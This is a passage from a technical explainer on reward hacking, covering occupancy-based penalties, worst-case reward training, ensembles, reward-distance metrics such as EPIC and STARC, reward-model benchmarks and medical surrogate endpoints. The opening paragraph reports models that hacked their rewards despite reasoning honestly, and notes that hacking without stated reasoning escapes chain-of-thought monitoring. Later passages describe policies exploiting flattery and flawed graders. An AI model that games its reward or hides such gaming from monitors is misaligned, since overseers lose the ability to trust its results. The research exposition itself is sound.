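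Unexpectedly, models trained with a higher KL penalty more often worked on an honest solution in their written reasoning and then used a hack anyway. The researchers suspect that this might be why these models misbehaved less in other ways, since a model that hacks without reasoning about it may have just memorised the trick. Such hacking would also be harder to catch by monitoring only the reasoning.

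## Limiting how far a policy can exploit a surrogate

The standard protection against over-optimisation is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Designers trust a surrogate because it tracked the task on behaviour they had already seen. Most of that behaviour came from the reference policy, so the penalty helps keep the new policy close to what they had seen. In the traffic simulation, for example, human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp and stay there, and a policy that also hardly ever does this can't gain much from the flaw in the average-speed reward. However, modest KL penalties did not stop the models at the AI Security Institute from learning to cheat.

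### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure μ, the share of its discounted time that it spends taking each action in each state:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = s, a_t = a)]

The last factor is 1 if the learner is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. These are the coordinates that Karwowski and colleagues used, rescaled to add up to 1. To measure how far a policy has moved from the reference policy, whose occupancy measure is μ₀, Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence:

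χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

It is zero when the two measures match, and large when the policy often does something that the reference policy rarely does.

Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Let G be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy. Then, with the true gain also in standard deviations,

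true gain ≥ (1/r) · (G − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the reference policy, it has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy measure from μ₀ to μ raises the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Its average under the new policy is G − r · (true gain), and rearranging gives the bound.

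In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, the correlation is 0.88. At β = 20, χ² is about 0.78, and the bound guarantees that average quality rises by at least 0.081. The actual rise is 0.114. At β = 200, the policy mostly gives the rare output C, so χ² is about 23. The bound then guarantees only that average quality falls by at most 0.201, and the actual fall is 0.188.

A designer can also maximise the bound directly. In this example, the resulting policy gives A about 95 percent of the time and C about 5 percent, with an average quality of 0.875. The ordinary KL penalty reaches 0.862 at its best setting.

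### What the bound requires

Maximising the bound means maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The designer therefore has to know r to set λ. If the proxy has a standard deviation of 1, λ should be 0.87 at r = 0.5, 0.44 at r = 0.9 and 0.14 at r = 0.99. A designer who overestimates r sets the penalty too low and loses the guarantee.

A learned reward model's prediction error on the reference policy's behaviour gives a lower bound on r. If the mean squared error is at most 20 percent of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.8.

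The policy must also never do anything that the reference policy never does, since this would make χ² infinite, so the bound can't guarantee an improvement that requires new behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues show that even without new behaviour, for every r between 0 and 1 there are tasks where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. In such a task, a designer relying only on the guarantee would keep the reference policy. Any guaranteed gain also depends heavily on the correlation. It is at most 0.63 · √χ² at r = 0.9, 0.27 · √χ² at r = 0.5 and 0.05 · √χ² at r = 0.1.

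The penalty does little to stop a policy from exploiting errors on behaviour that is already common under the reference policy. If the reference policy flatters users half the time, a policy that always flatters them has a χ² of only 1. This error will lower the r that a designer measures on representative behaviour, but the surrogate will still reward flattery. The bound also covers only the reward that the designer used to measure r. If that was the flawed task reward for stacking Lego blocks, the bound does not protect against a policy that flips them instead.

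### Why a KL penalty on actions gives less protection

The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities in each state, not the time spent there. This matters in long tasks, where small changes in behaviour can add up. In the glucose simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the action probabilities but can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of penalties on action probabilities that includes KL, no penalty can guarantee an improvement in every environment. In their proof, the learner can move from a good state to a bad one but cannot return. The proxy gives the bad state a higher reward than the good one, but it agrees with the true reward in two other states, which keeps the overall correlation positive.

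Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the reference policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1 percent per step. It then spends half its discounted time in the good state and half in the bad state. A policy that leaves with a probability of 2 percent spends only a third of its discounted time in the good state, although the KL divergence between the two policies' choices there is about 0.004. If the discount factor approaches 1 and both leaving probabilities shrink in proportion to the remaining gap, the divergence shrinks towards zero but the shift towards the bad state doesn't.

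The result depends on averaging the penalty over steps. The discounted sum of the per-step KL divergences is never smaller than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, so a penalty on the sum gives more protection than the theorem might suggest.

For a language model that answers a single prompt, the response is one action in one state, so comparing actions is the same as comparing occupancy measures. This isn't true for a model that uses tools or holds a conversation, because the model's words don't fully determine what happens next.

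χ² also grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favors outputs that are rare under the reference policy. If a policy always gives an output that the reference policy gives once in a million times, the KL divergence is about 14 and χ² is about a million. In Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of about 0.15 has a χ² of about 100,000.

### Results with an occupancy penalty

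The occupancy measures are usually too large to compute, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the current policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. They adjust the reward using this network's output, which estimates the logarithm of μ/μ₀. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty strength they tried, where higher is better.

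| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL on actions | Proxy, χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, the policy did much worse than the reference policy in every setting. The occupancy penalty prevented this and achieved most of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose settings. The KL penalty on actions also prevented it, but produced almost no improvement in the pandemic setting and none in glucose. The best result in the pandemic setting, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the occupancy of states alone, so comparing occupancy measures seems to have mattered more there than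 using χ².

In the language-model setting, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. The χ² penalty outperformed the KL penalty by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs. The researchers did not train a policy on the larger reward model because they found that a policy could hack it too.

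These results show what the penalties can achieve with a well-chosen strength. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength using the true reward, which a designer normally can't do.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible on the one where it does worst.

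This sounds like an endless search, but the worst case has a formula. Any such reward, once rescaled, is r times the rescaled proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst reward uses this second part to penalise whatever the trained policy does more often than the reference policy, as far as the correlation allows. The policy's gain on that reward is

r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

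This is the exact worst case, so it is never lower than the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues. For outputs A, B and C at β = 20, it gives a gain of 0.114, while the bound gives 0.081. The actual gain is also 0.114, because with three outputs only two rewards have the required correlation, mean and variance, and the true quality is the less favourable one.

In experiments, worst-case training greatly improved the worst case. Under the worst plausible reward in the traffic setting, the ORPO policy scored about 19,600 standard deviations below the reference policy's average, while the policy from worst-case training scored 268 below it. In the pandemic setting, ORPO scored about 5.3 million below and worst-case training 63 below. However, the reference policy scores zero on this measure, so the best possible policy would score at least zero. The trained policies were therefore far from optimal,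 and none was guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference policy on every plausible reward.

The extra caution also lowered true reward relative to ORPO in two settings. In traffic, the reference policy scored −1,004, ORPO −666 and worst-case training −750, so worst-case training lost about a quarter of ORPO's improvement over the reference policy. In the language-model setting, the scores were 15.97, 16.51 and 16.32, a loss of about a third. Worst-case training did slightly better than ORPO in glucose. In the pandemic setting, it scored −11.01, compared with −12.84 for ORPO and −12.01 for the reference policy.

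These last two advantages probably come from better estimates of the occupancy measures rather than from the worst-case objective. Liu and colleagues found that the network in the original ORPO was undertrained, so the policy still visited states that the reference policy never reached. When they trained that network more thoroughly and kept ORPO's objective, scores in the glucose and pandemic settings were almost the same as with worst-case training.

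Choosing r is a more serious problem. The researchers tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in the traffic, pandemic and glucose settings and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. Worst-case training beat the reference policy in only 13 of the 36 cases. In traffic, it did so only at r = 0.3 and r = 0.4, and at r = 0.9 it scored −1,337, worse than not training. The researchers chose r by the estimated worst-case result, which doesn't require the true reward, and in all four settings their choice was one of the values that beat the reference policy.

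If the designer can get the true reward for a few examples, they can estimate r directly, but a small sample makes the estimate imprecise. With 50 examples and a measured correlation of 0.6, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.75. Using the lower end is more cautious.

The set of plausible rewards can also include absurd ones. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The worst case is then a short, readable list of weights that shows where a policy is vulnerable. With the proxy's own features, this version's worst-case score was positive in both settings they tried, at 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic setting. When they used the true reward's features instead, some of which the policy had not trained on, the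 scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. In the pandemic setting, the worst-case weights fell mainly on political cost, a feature the proxy omits.

So the linear version doesn't protect against a consideration that nobody has listed. The general version doesn't use a list, but correlation doesn't constrain the reward for behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The worst plausible reward for that behaviour has no lower limit, so the researchers had to leave the behaviour out of the worst-case figures and report separately how often it occurred.

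### Several reward models instead of one

An older approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues studied it in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Suppose three models give one answer scores of 7, 7 and 7, and another answer scores of 10, 9 and 4. The second answer has the higher average (7.7 against 7), but the first has the higher minimum (7 against 4). Using the minimum is more cautious because the policy must score well with every model and can't gain from an error that only one of them makes.

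Averaging reduces errors that are independent between models. If five models have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, their average has an error variance of 0.2. But if half of each model's error variance comes from an error that all the models share, the average has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5.

Taking the minimum doesn't remove shared errors either. If all three models give a confident but wrong answer a 9, its average and minimum scores are both 9. The models are likely to agree in this way when they learn from the same preference data. If the people who supplied the data tended to prefer confident answers, every model can learn that preference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded in their 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

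Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble in their language-model experiment. It had the highest proxy score of all the methods, but its true reward was 16.12, only slightly above the reference policy's 15.97 and below that of either ORPO or worst-case training. This was one small experiment. An ensemble can also be combined with ORPO or worst-case training, because its combined score can serve as the proxy.

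A designer can also limit the information a grader receives. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it does not show a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) to automated graders during reinforcement learning. This does not correct any errors in how the graders score the final output.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Ensembles can also indicate how far to trust a reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces a reward's influence when several networks disagree strongly about an action's long-term value, or when annotators disagree strongly about how to rate the action. The agent can then choose an action with a lower but more certain value over one with a higher expected value.

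This discount is less drastic than taking the minimum, because the designer can set how strongly each kind of disagreement counts. It also lowers the reward for actions that are common under the reference policy but divide annotators, which the χ² penalty does not penalize.

Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking than with standard methods, in tests that included grid worlds and simulated robots. The three annotators were programs standing in for people, so the result doesn't show how well human disagreement reveals a bad reward. Singha also proves that learning converges to a unique solution, but this doesn't mean the solution is good.

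The method assumes that the average size of the reward's error is limited by an increasing function of the two uncertainties, so the reward can't be far wrong where the networks agree with one another and the annotators do too. Shared errors violate this assumption. If every annotator gives credit for invented vital signs in a clinical note, their ratings agree and the discount is small, even though the reward is too high.

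Neither uncertainty measure directly captures the gap between the proxy and the true reward. Singha models the annotators' ratings as noisy readings of the proxy, so their spread reflects noise in the readings, not the proxy's accuracy. The value networks are also trained on the proxy. If the policy keeps exploiting an error in the proxy, the networks get more data about it and their high value estimates will tend to converge, so the discount can shrink just as the exploit becomes established. A good action that the learner has rarely tried can also get a large discount because it is unfamiliar.

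### Treating the written reward as evidence

The methods so far make the surrogate's score more conservative. Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell et al.) instead uses the written reward as evidence of what the designer probably meant.

The method needs a model of how designers choose rewards. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if training on it would produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. The probability of writing a particular reward is proportional to

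exp(β · true return of the resulting policy)

where β here measures how reliably the designer picks good rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible intention.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot that gives lava a value of 0, the same as ordinary ground. Either lava is harmless or the designer forgot about it, and both seem equally likely beforehand. If the designer's test maps contained no lava, the robot would have behaved the same on them whatever value lava had. The 0 is therefore no evidence about whether lava is harmful. The chance that it is stays at 50 percent, so a robot that plans cautiously will go around it.

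Now suppose the test maps did contain lava. Crossing it has a true return of 5 if lava is harmless and −5 if it is harmful, while a detour returns 3 in either case. The designer could have given lava a value of 0, which makes the robot cross, or a large penalty, which makes it take the detour. With β = 1, a designer who knows that lava is harmless writes 0 with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 88 percent. One who knows that it is harmful writes 0 with probability e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e³), or about 0.03 percent. A robot that sees a 0 can therefore conclude that the chance of harmful lava is below 1 in 2,000.

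The two cases have the same written reward, but the robot should behave differently in them. A penalty for leaving the reference policy would also discourage the robot from crossing unfamiliar lava, but it would discourage crossing a new kind of pavement just as much. Inverse reward design can treat lava and pavement differently if the robot starts with different beliefs about them.

Inverse reward design requires a list of the features that might matter and a starting probability for each possible objective. If the features can't represent lava, the robot can't account for uncertainty about lava's value. The designer's reward must also be reliable in the situations they considered. In the Lego task, the designers considered the right situation but still wrote a reward that favoured flipping the block. Inverse reward design would treat that reward as good evidence that they wanted the block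 flipped.

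## Comparing a surrogate with the task reward before training

Several of these safeguards depend on how closely the surrogate follows the task reward. A designer can estimate this before training by scoring a sample of outputs with both and computing the correlation. But even a fairly high correlation with the task reward may be no evidence that the surrogate follows the intended objective.

Suppose the surrogate S has a correlation of 0.7 with the task reward T, and T has a correlation of 0.7 with the intended objective I, all over the same outputs. Rescale all three to have mean 0 and variance 1. The part of S that follows T is then 0.7T, and the remainder has variance 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The same holds for I, so

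S = 0.7T + √0.51 · U

I = 0.7T + √0.51 · V

where U and V have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with T. Multiplying the two lines and taking the average gives

corr(S, I) = 0.49 + 0.51 · corr(U, V)

The correlation between U and V can be anything from −1 to 1, so the correlation between S and I can be anything from −0.02 to 1. The correlation between S and I is lowest when V = −U. For example, the surrogate might favour long answers and people might prefer short ones, while the task reward ignores length.

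If one measure has correlation a with a second, and the second has correlation b with a third, the lowest possible correlation between the first and third is ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), which is positive only if a² + b² is more than 1. With two correlations of 0.9, the minimum is 0.62, and a third link of 0.9 lowers it to about 0.22. The clinical-notes experiment has such a chain, from the completeness judge to GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings to a physician's opinion, and the researchers could measure only the first link. The true correlation will usually be higher than the minimum, but a designer can't tell how much higher without measuring the intended objective on some outputs.

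### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Two rewards can also have a low correlation and still lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move between a hall and a kitchen, with a discount factor of 0.5. The task reward is 1 for each step that ends in the kitchen. A delayed version gives 2 for each step that starts in the kitchen. Over the four possible moves, the correlation between these rewards is zero. They still rank all policies identically, because the delayed version pays 2 one step after the robot reaches the kitchen, and discounting reduces that to 1. The two rewards differ by potential-based shaping, with a potential of −2 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall.

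An arrival bonus of 1 for moving from the hall to the kitchen looks better, with a correlation of 0.58. But a robot trained on it keeps leaving the kitchen and returning to collect the bonus again.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that avoids this problem. It first converts each reward to a canonical form:

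C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from a chosen distribution, and A is an action drawn from another. If shaping raises the potential of s, R(s, a, s′) falls and −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The other two terms cancel changes in the potential of s′ and any constant added to the reward.

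In the example, suppose the formula samples each room with probability 0.5. The delayed reward then averages 0 for moves from the hall, 2 for moves from the kitchen and 1 overall, so its canonical value for moving from the kitchen to the hall is 2 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5.

| Move | Task | Delayed | Arrival | Task, canonical | Delayed, canonical | Arrival, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
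| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the canonical rewards over a sample of moves and converts it to the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. The delayed reward is at distance 0 from the task reward. The canonical forms of the arrival bonus and the task reward have a correlation of 0.45, which gives a distance of 0.53.

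The Pearson distance satisfies the triangle inequality. Suppose a designer builds a stand-in that is easier to evaluate than the task reward and knows it is within 0.1 of the task reward. A surrogate at distance 0.2 from the stand-in is then at most 0.3 from the task reward. This bound is slightly looser than the direct bound on correlations. If the surrogate and the task reward each have a correlation of 0.7 with the stand-in, the triangle inequality guarantees that their correlation with each other is at least −0.2, while the direct bound guarantees at least −0.02.

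Gleave and colleagues also prove that training perfectly on the surrogate loses at most

16K · ‖R‖ / (1 − γ) · EPIC distance

in task return, where ‖R‖ measures the size of the task reward. K is large if the optimal policies often make moves that are rare in the sample. The loss therefore shrinks to zero as the distance does, but the bound can be very loose. For the arrival bonus it is above 40, although no policy in that example can lose more than 2.

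In their experiments, a simulated point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Two learned rewards had EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, and policies trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two others had distances of 0.57 and 0.78 and led to scores of −27 and −31. Low distances also predicted good results after the researchers moved the wall.

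They then designed a bad reward that would still measure as close to the true reward. It matched the true reward except near one spot beyond the wall, away from the best route to the goal, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on moves from a random policy, and lower still on moves from an expert policy. Both distances were smaller than those of the good learned rewards, but a policy trained on this reward scored −30. The distance rose to 0.40 only when the sample mixed random and expert behaviour, which sometimes reached the spot.

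### STARC and its criticism of EPIC

EPIC can give a small distance to a bad surrogate even when the sample covers everything. Suppose every action leads to a red or a blue state with equal probability. The task reward and the surrogate both give 100 for red and −100 for blue, but the task reward adds 1 for choosing left, while the surrogate adds 1 for choosing right. The ±100 terms average out to zero whatever the learner does, so the surrogate ranks policies in the opposite order to the task reward. But those terms dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is only 0.005. EPIC's bound on the loss still holds because it grows with the size of the reward, but here it is at least eight times the largest possible loss.

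Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper that Gleave co-wrote, make this criticism in general form. They propose a family of distances that also ignore how a reward varies between possible next states, as long as its average for each action stays the same. One canonical form is

C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

The average runs over the next states S′ that the environment actually produces, and V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. The method then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. In the red and blue example, the large amounts disappear. The task reward becomes 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, and the surrogate becomes −0.5 for left and 0.5 for right, so the distance between them is the largest possible.

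Let J be the task return, and let d be the STARC distance between the task reward and the surrogate. For every pair of policies where the surrogate ranks π′ at least as high as π,

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ U · (highest J − lowest J) · d

There is also at least one such pair for which

J(π) − J(π′) ≥ L · (highest J − lowest J) · d

U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment. The upper bound means a small distance rules out a large loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. The lower bound means a large distance always reflects a real disagreement between the rewards. EPIC provides neither bound. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even if they rank all policies identically in every environment.

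Part of this difference is deliberate. Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that would still be useful if the environment changed, and they point out that no such distance can have a lower bound. If actions have no effect in the new environment, all policies earn the same reward and no surrogate can do harm. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment, so designers have to recompute the distance whenever the environment changes.

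In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC. Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it, when the true distance is 0, and 1.71 between the same reward and its negative, when the true distance is 2. The estimates put the test rewards in the right order, so a designer could use them to help choose between surrogates, but not to show that any one surrogate was safe.

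### Why language models are harder

Computing EPIC's canonical form exactly requires the reward for every possible move. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this is feasible only in small environments. Exact STARC distances have the same limitation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible 100-token responses, so a designer has to rely on samples.

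When a model answers a single prompt, these distances also have little to remove. STARC's canonical form is just the response's reward minus the average reward for that prompt, so the result is close to an ordinary correlation within prompts. A uniform sample of responses would be almost entirely gibberish, but a sample from the reference policy can miss a rare error, as the expert's moves missed the spot behind the wall. The designer also has to obtain the task reward for every sampled response, which the surrogate was usually meant to avoid.

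The guarantees are also stricter than most designers need because they cover every possible policy, including one that outputs only the strings a reward model overrates most. A reward model could therefore have a large STARC distance from the task reward and still be useful for a short training run with a KL penalty.

### Accuracy on preference pairs

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the better answer the higher score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test of this kind. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. These prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, precise instructions and staying on topic. The remaining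 prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several equally good answers. They test whether the reward model prefers all of the good answers to the wrong ones without strongly favouring one.

The researchers first checked whether scores on this benchmark predicted results from best-of-n sampling. A language model with 8 billion parameters generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they selected.

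The benchmark score was a much poorer guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with PPO on 17 different reward models. Low scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which came from a different base model than the policy, barely improved it. Reward models whose preference data used different prompts from the policy's training also did worse. The researchers therefore recommend copying the method used to train a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

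The reported result for each reward model is the best over several settings and points in training. This hides any decline from over-optimisation, and a designer without the final tests couldn't pick the same settings and stopping point. The experiment therefore measures how much a reward model can help, but not how safe it is to train on for a long time.

The 17 reward models' scores on other benchmarks had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with their scores on RewardBench 2, but those benchmarks predicted PPO results no better. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with results after reinforcement learning. Agreement between benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that any of them predicts how well a reward model will work in training.

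### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher, not by how much. Suppose a policy gives a good answer and a bad one equally often, and almost never gives any other. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both are perfectly accurate on this pair, but at the start of training the second pushes the policy towards the good answer 50 times as strongly. Rescaling the models to the same range may not help, because the first may already give scores of 0 and 1 to answers that the policy hardly ever produces.

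Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

where the variance is over answers from the initial policy. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit is 10 times higher. It applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score.

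They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The inaccurate model can give one good response a far higher score than any other. Training then quickly makes that response common, so the model's mistakes about the other responses matter little at first.

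To test this, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. They also built a reward that ranked every answer correctly but gave the answers similar scores. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models, and could fall.

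After one epoch, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and a broader measure of accuracy predicted improvement best, at 0.94. But these figures cover only a few reward models, including the one built to be accurate and slow. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rose together, so we can't tell from them which mattered more. The proof is also for the plain training objective, so the limit doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which rescales scores within each group.

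Accuracy also depends on whose answers the designer uses to measure it. The ordinary reward model trained only on other models' answers was correct on 76 percent of pairs written by other models, the best of the five, but on only 59 percent of pairs written by the policy, the worst of the five. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

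They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly. In their survey, Liu and colleagues recommend testing reward models the way developers will use them.

A surrogate's accuracy still affects how much the policy exploits it. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy exploited the more accurate grader much less than the weak one. But the weak grader's 83 percent agreement with the panel before training gave little indication of how much the policy would exploit it.

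### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial that waits for deaths or disability can take years, so they often measure something faster, such as blood pressure or tumour size. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes: a test for no treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for no treatment effect on the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists the conditions that researchers check in practice:

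1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. Once the analysis adjusts for the surrogate, the treatment has no further effect on the true outcome.

The last condition is the most demanding. In symbols,

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

One standard for a surrogate is that, if two patients have the same surrogate value, knowing which treatment each received doesn't help predict their outcomes. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers such criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

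The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known example of how a surrogate can fail. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress such heartbeats. The trial included only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had been shown to suppress. Results published in 1991 compared two of the drugs with placebo. Within about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate, the frequency of irregular heartbeats, but more than doubled the death rate, probably because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

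Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the true outcome, but makes the outcome worse. In CAST, the likely reason is that the drugs affected survival in a way that the surrogate didn't measure. The paradox can also arise without such a side effect. Suppose training a language model raises its score by 1 on each of 90 easy prompts, where quality doesn't change, and lowers it by 1 on each of 10 hard prompts, where quality falls by 5. The average score rises by 0.8 and the average quality falls by 0.5, although score and quality don't move in opposite directions on any prompt.

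### What carries over to a trained policy

CAST's main lesson also applies to language models, where the treatment is training on the surrogate. A correlation between the surrogate and the task reward in the reference policy's outputs doesn't show how training on the surrogate will affect the task reward, just as a correlation in untreated patients doesn't show what will happen when a treatment changes the surrogate.

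The direct equivalent of Prentice's fourth condition is that, among outputs with the same surrogate score, quality should not depend on which policy wrote them. Suppose physicians rate clinical notes with a surrogate score of 8, and give an average of 7 to those the reference policy wrote but only 5 to those the trained policy wrote. Then training has raised the surrogate score partly in ways that don't improve the notes.

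Even this comparison can mislead. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that Prentice's criteria don't account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, and that satisfying them doesn't establish a causal link. For example, the difficulty of a medical case can affect both a note's score and its quality. Among notes that score 8, the reference policy's might mostly describe easy cases, while the trained policy's describe harder ones. Designers can reduce this problem more easily than doctors can, because they can run both policies on the same cases as often as they like, whereas a patient usually receives only one treatment at a time.

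Prentice's definition itself is much less useful here. In a drug trial, nobody knows beforehand whether the treatment will change the surrogate, so finding an effect is informative. Training changes a policy to raise the surrogate score, so a higher score is expected whether or not quality has improved. The designer needs to know whether quality rose or fell, and by how much, and a test for whether there is any effect doesn't show either.

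Reinforcement learning also repeatedly adjusts the policy towards whatever scores well, including outputs that the surrogate overrates. A drug's side effects don't adapt this way during a trial. Developers may choose a drug because it does well on a surrogate, as happened before CAST, but they choose from a limited number of drugs. A successful trial is therefore better evidence for giving the same drug to similar patients than one training run in which a surrogate worked is for using it in a longer run or with a more capable policy.

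The fourth condition also requires outputs from the trained policy, which don't exist before training. Best-of-n sampling is a partial substitute. The designer can have the reference policy write 64 notes for each case, keep the highest-scoring one, and ask physicians whether the selected notes are as good as ordinary notes with the same scores. If they are worse, that is an early warning. If they are not, the designer still learns little about outputs too rare to appear among the 64.

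## Choosing which outputs to audit and watching the training run

Suppose a judge badly overrates 1 in 1,000 of the reference policy's outputs. The designer asks experts to rate 300 random outputs and compares their ratings with the judge's scores. The probability that the sample contains none of the overrated outputs is 0.999^300, or about 74 percent. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the designer would need about 3,000 ratings.

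Training finds the same outputs much more easily. If the judge scores them one point above everything else, the exponential solution raises their share from 0.1 percent to about 75 percent at β = 8. Three random outputs from the trained policy would then include at least one of them 98 percent of the time. So before the real training run, it makes sense to audit the outputs that training on the judge would make common.

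### Envelope sampling

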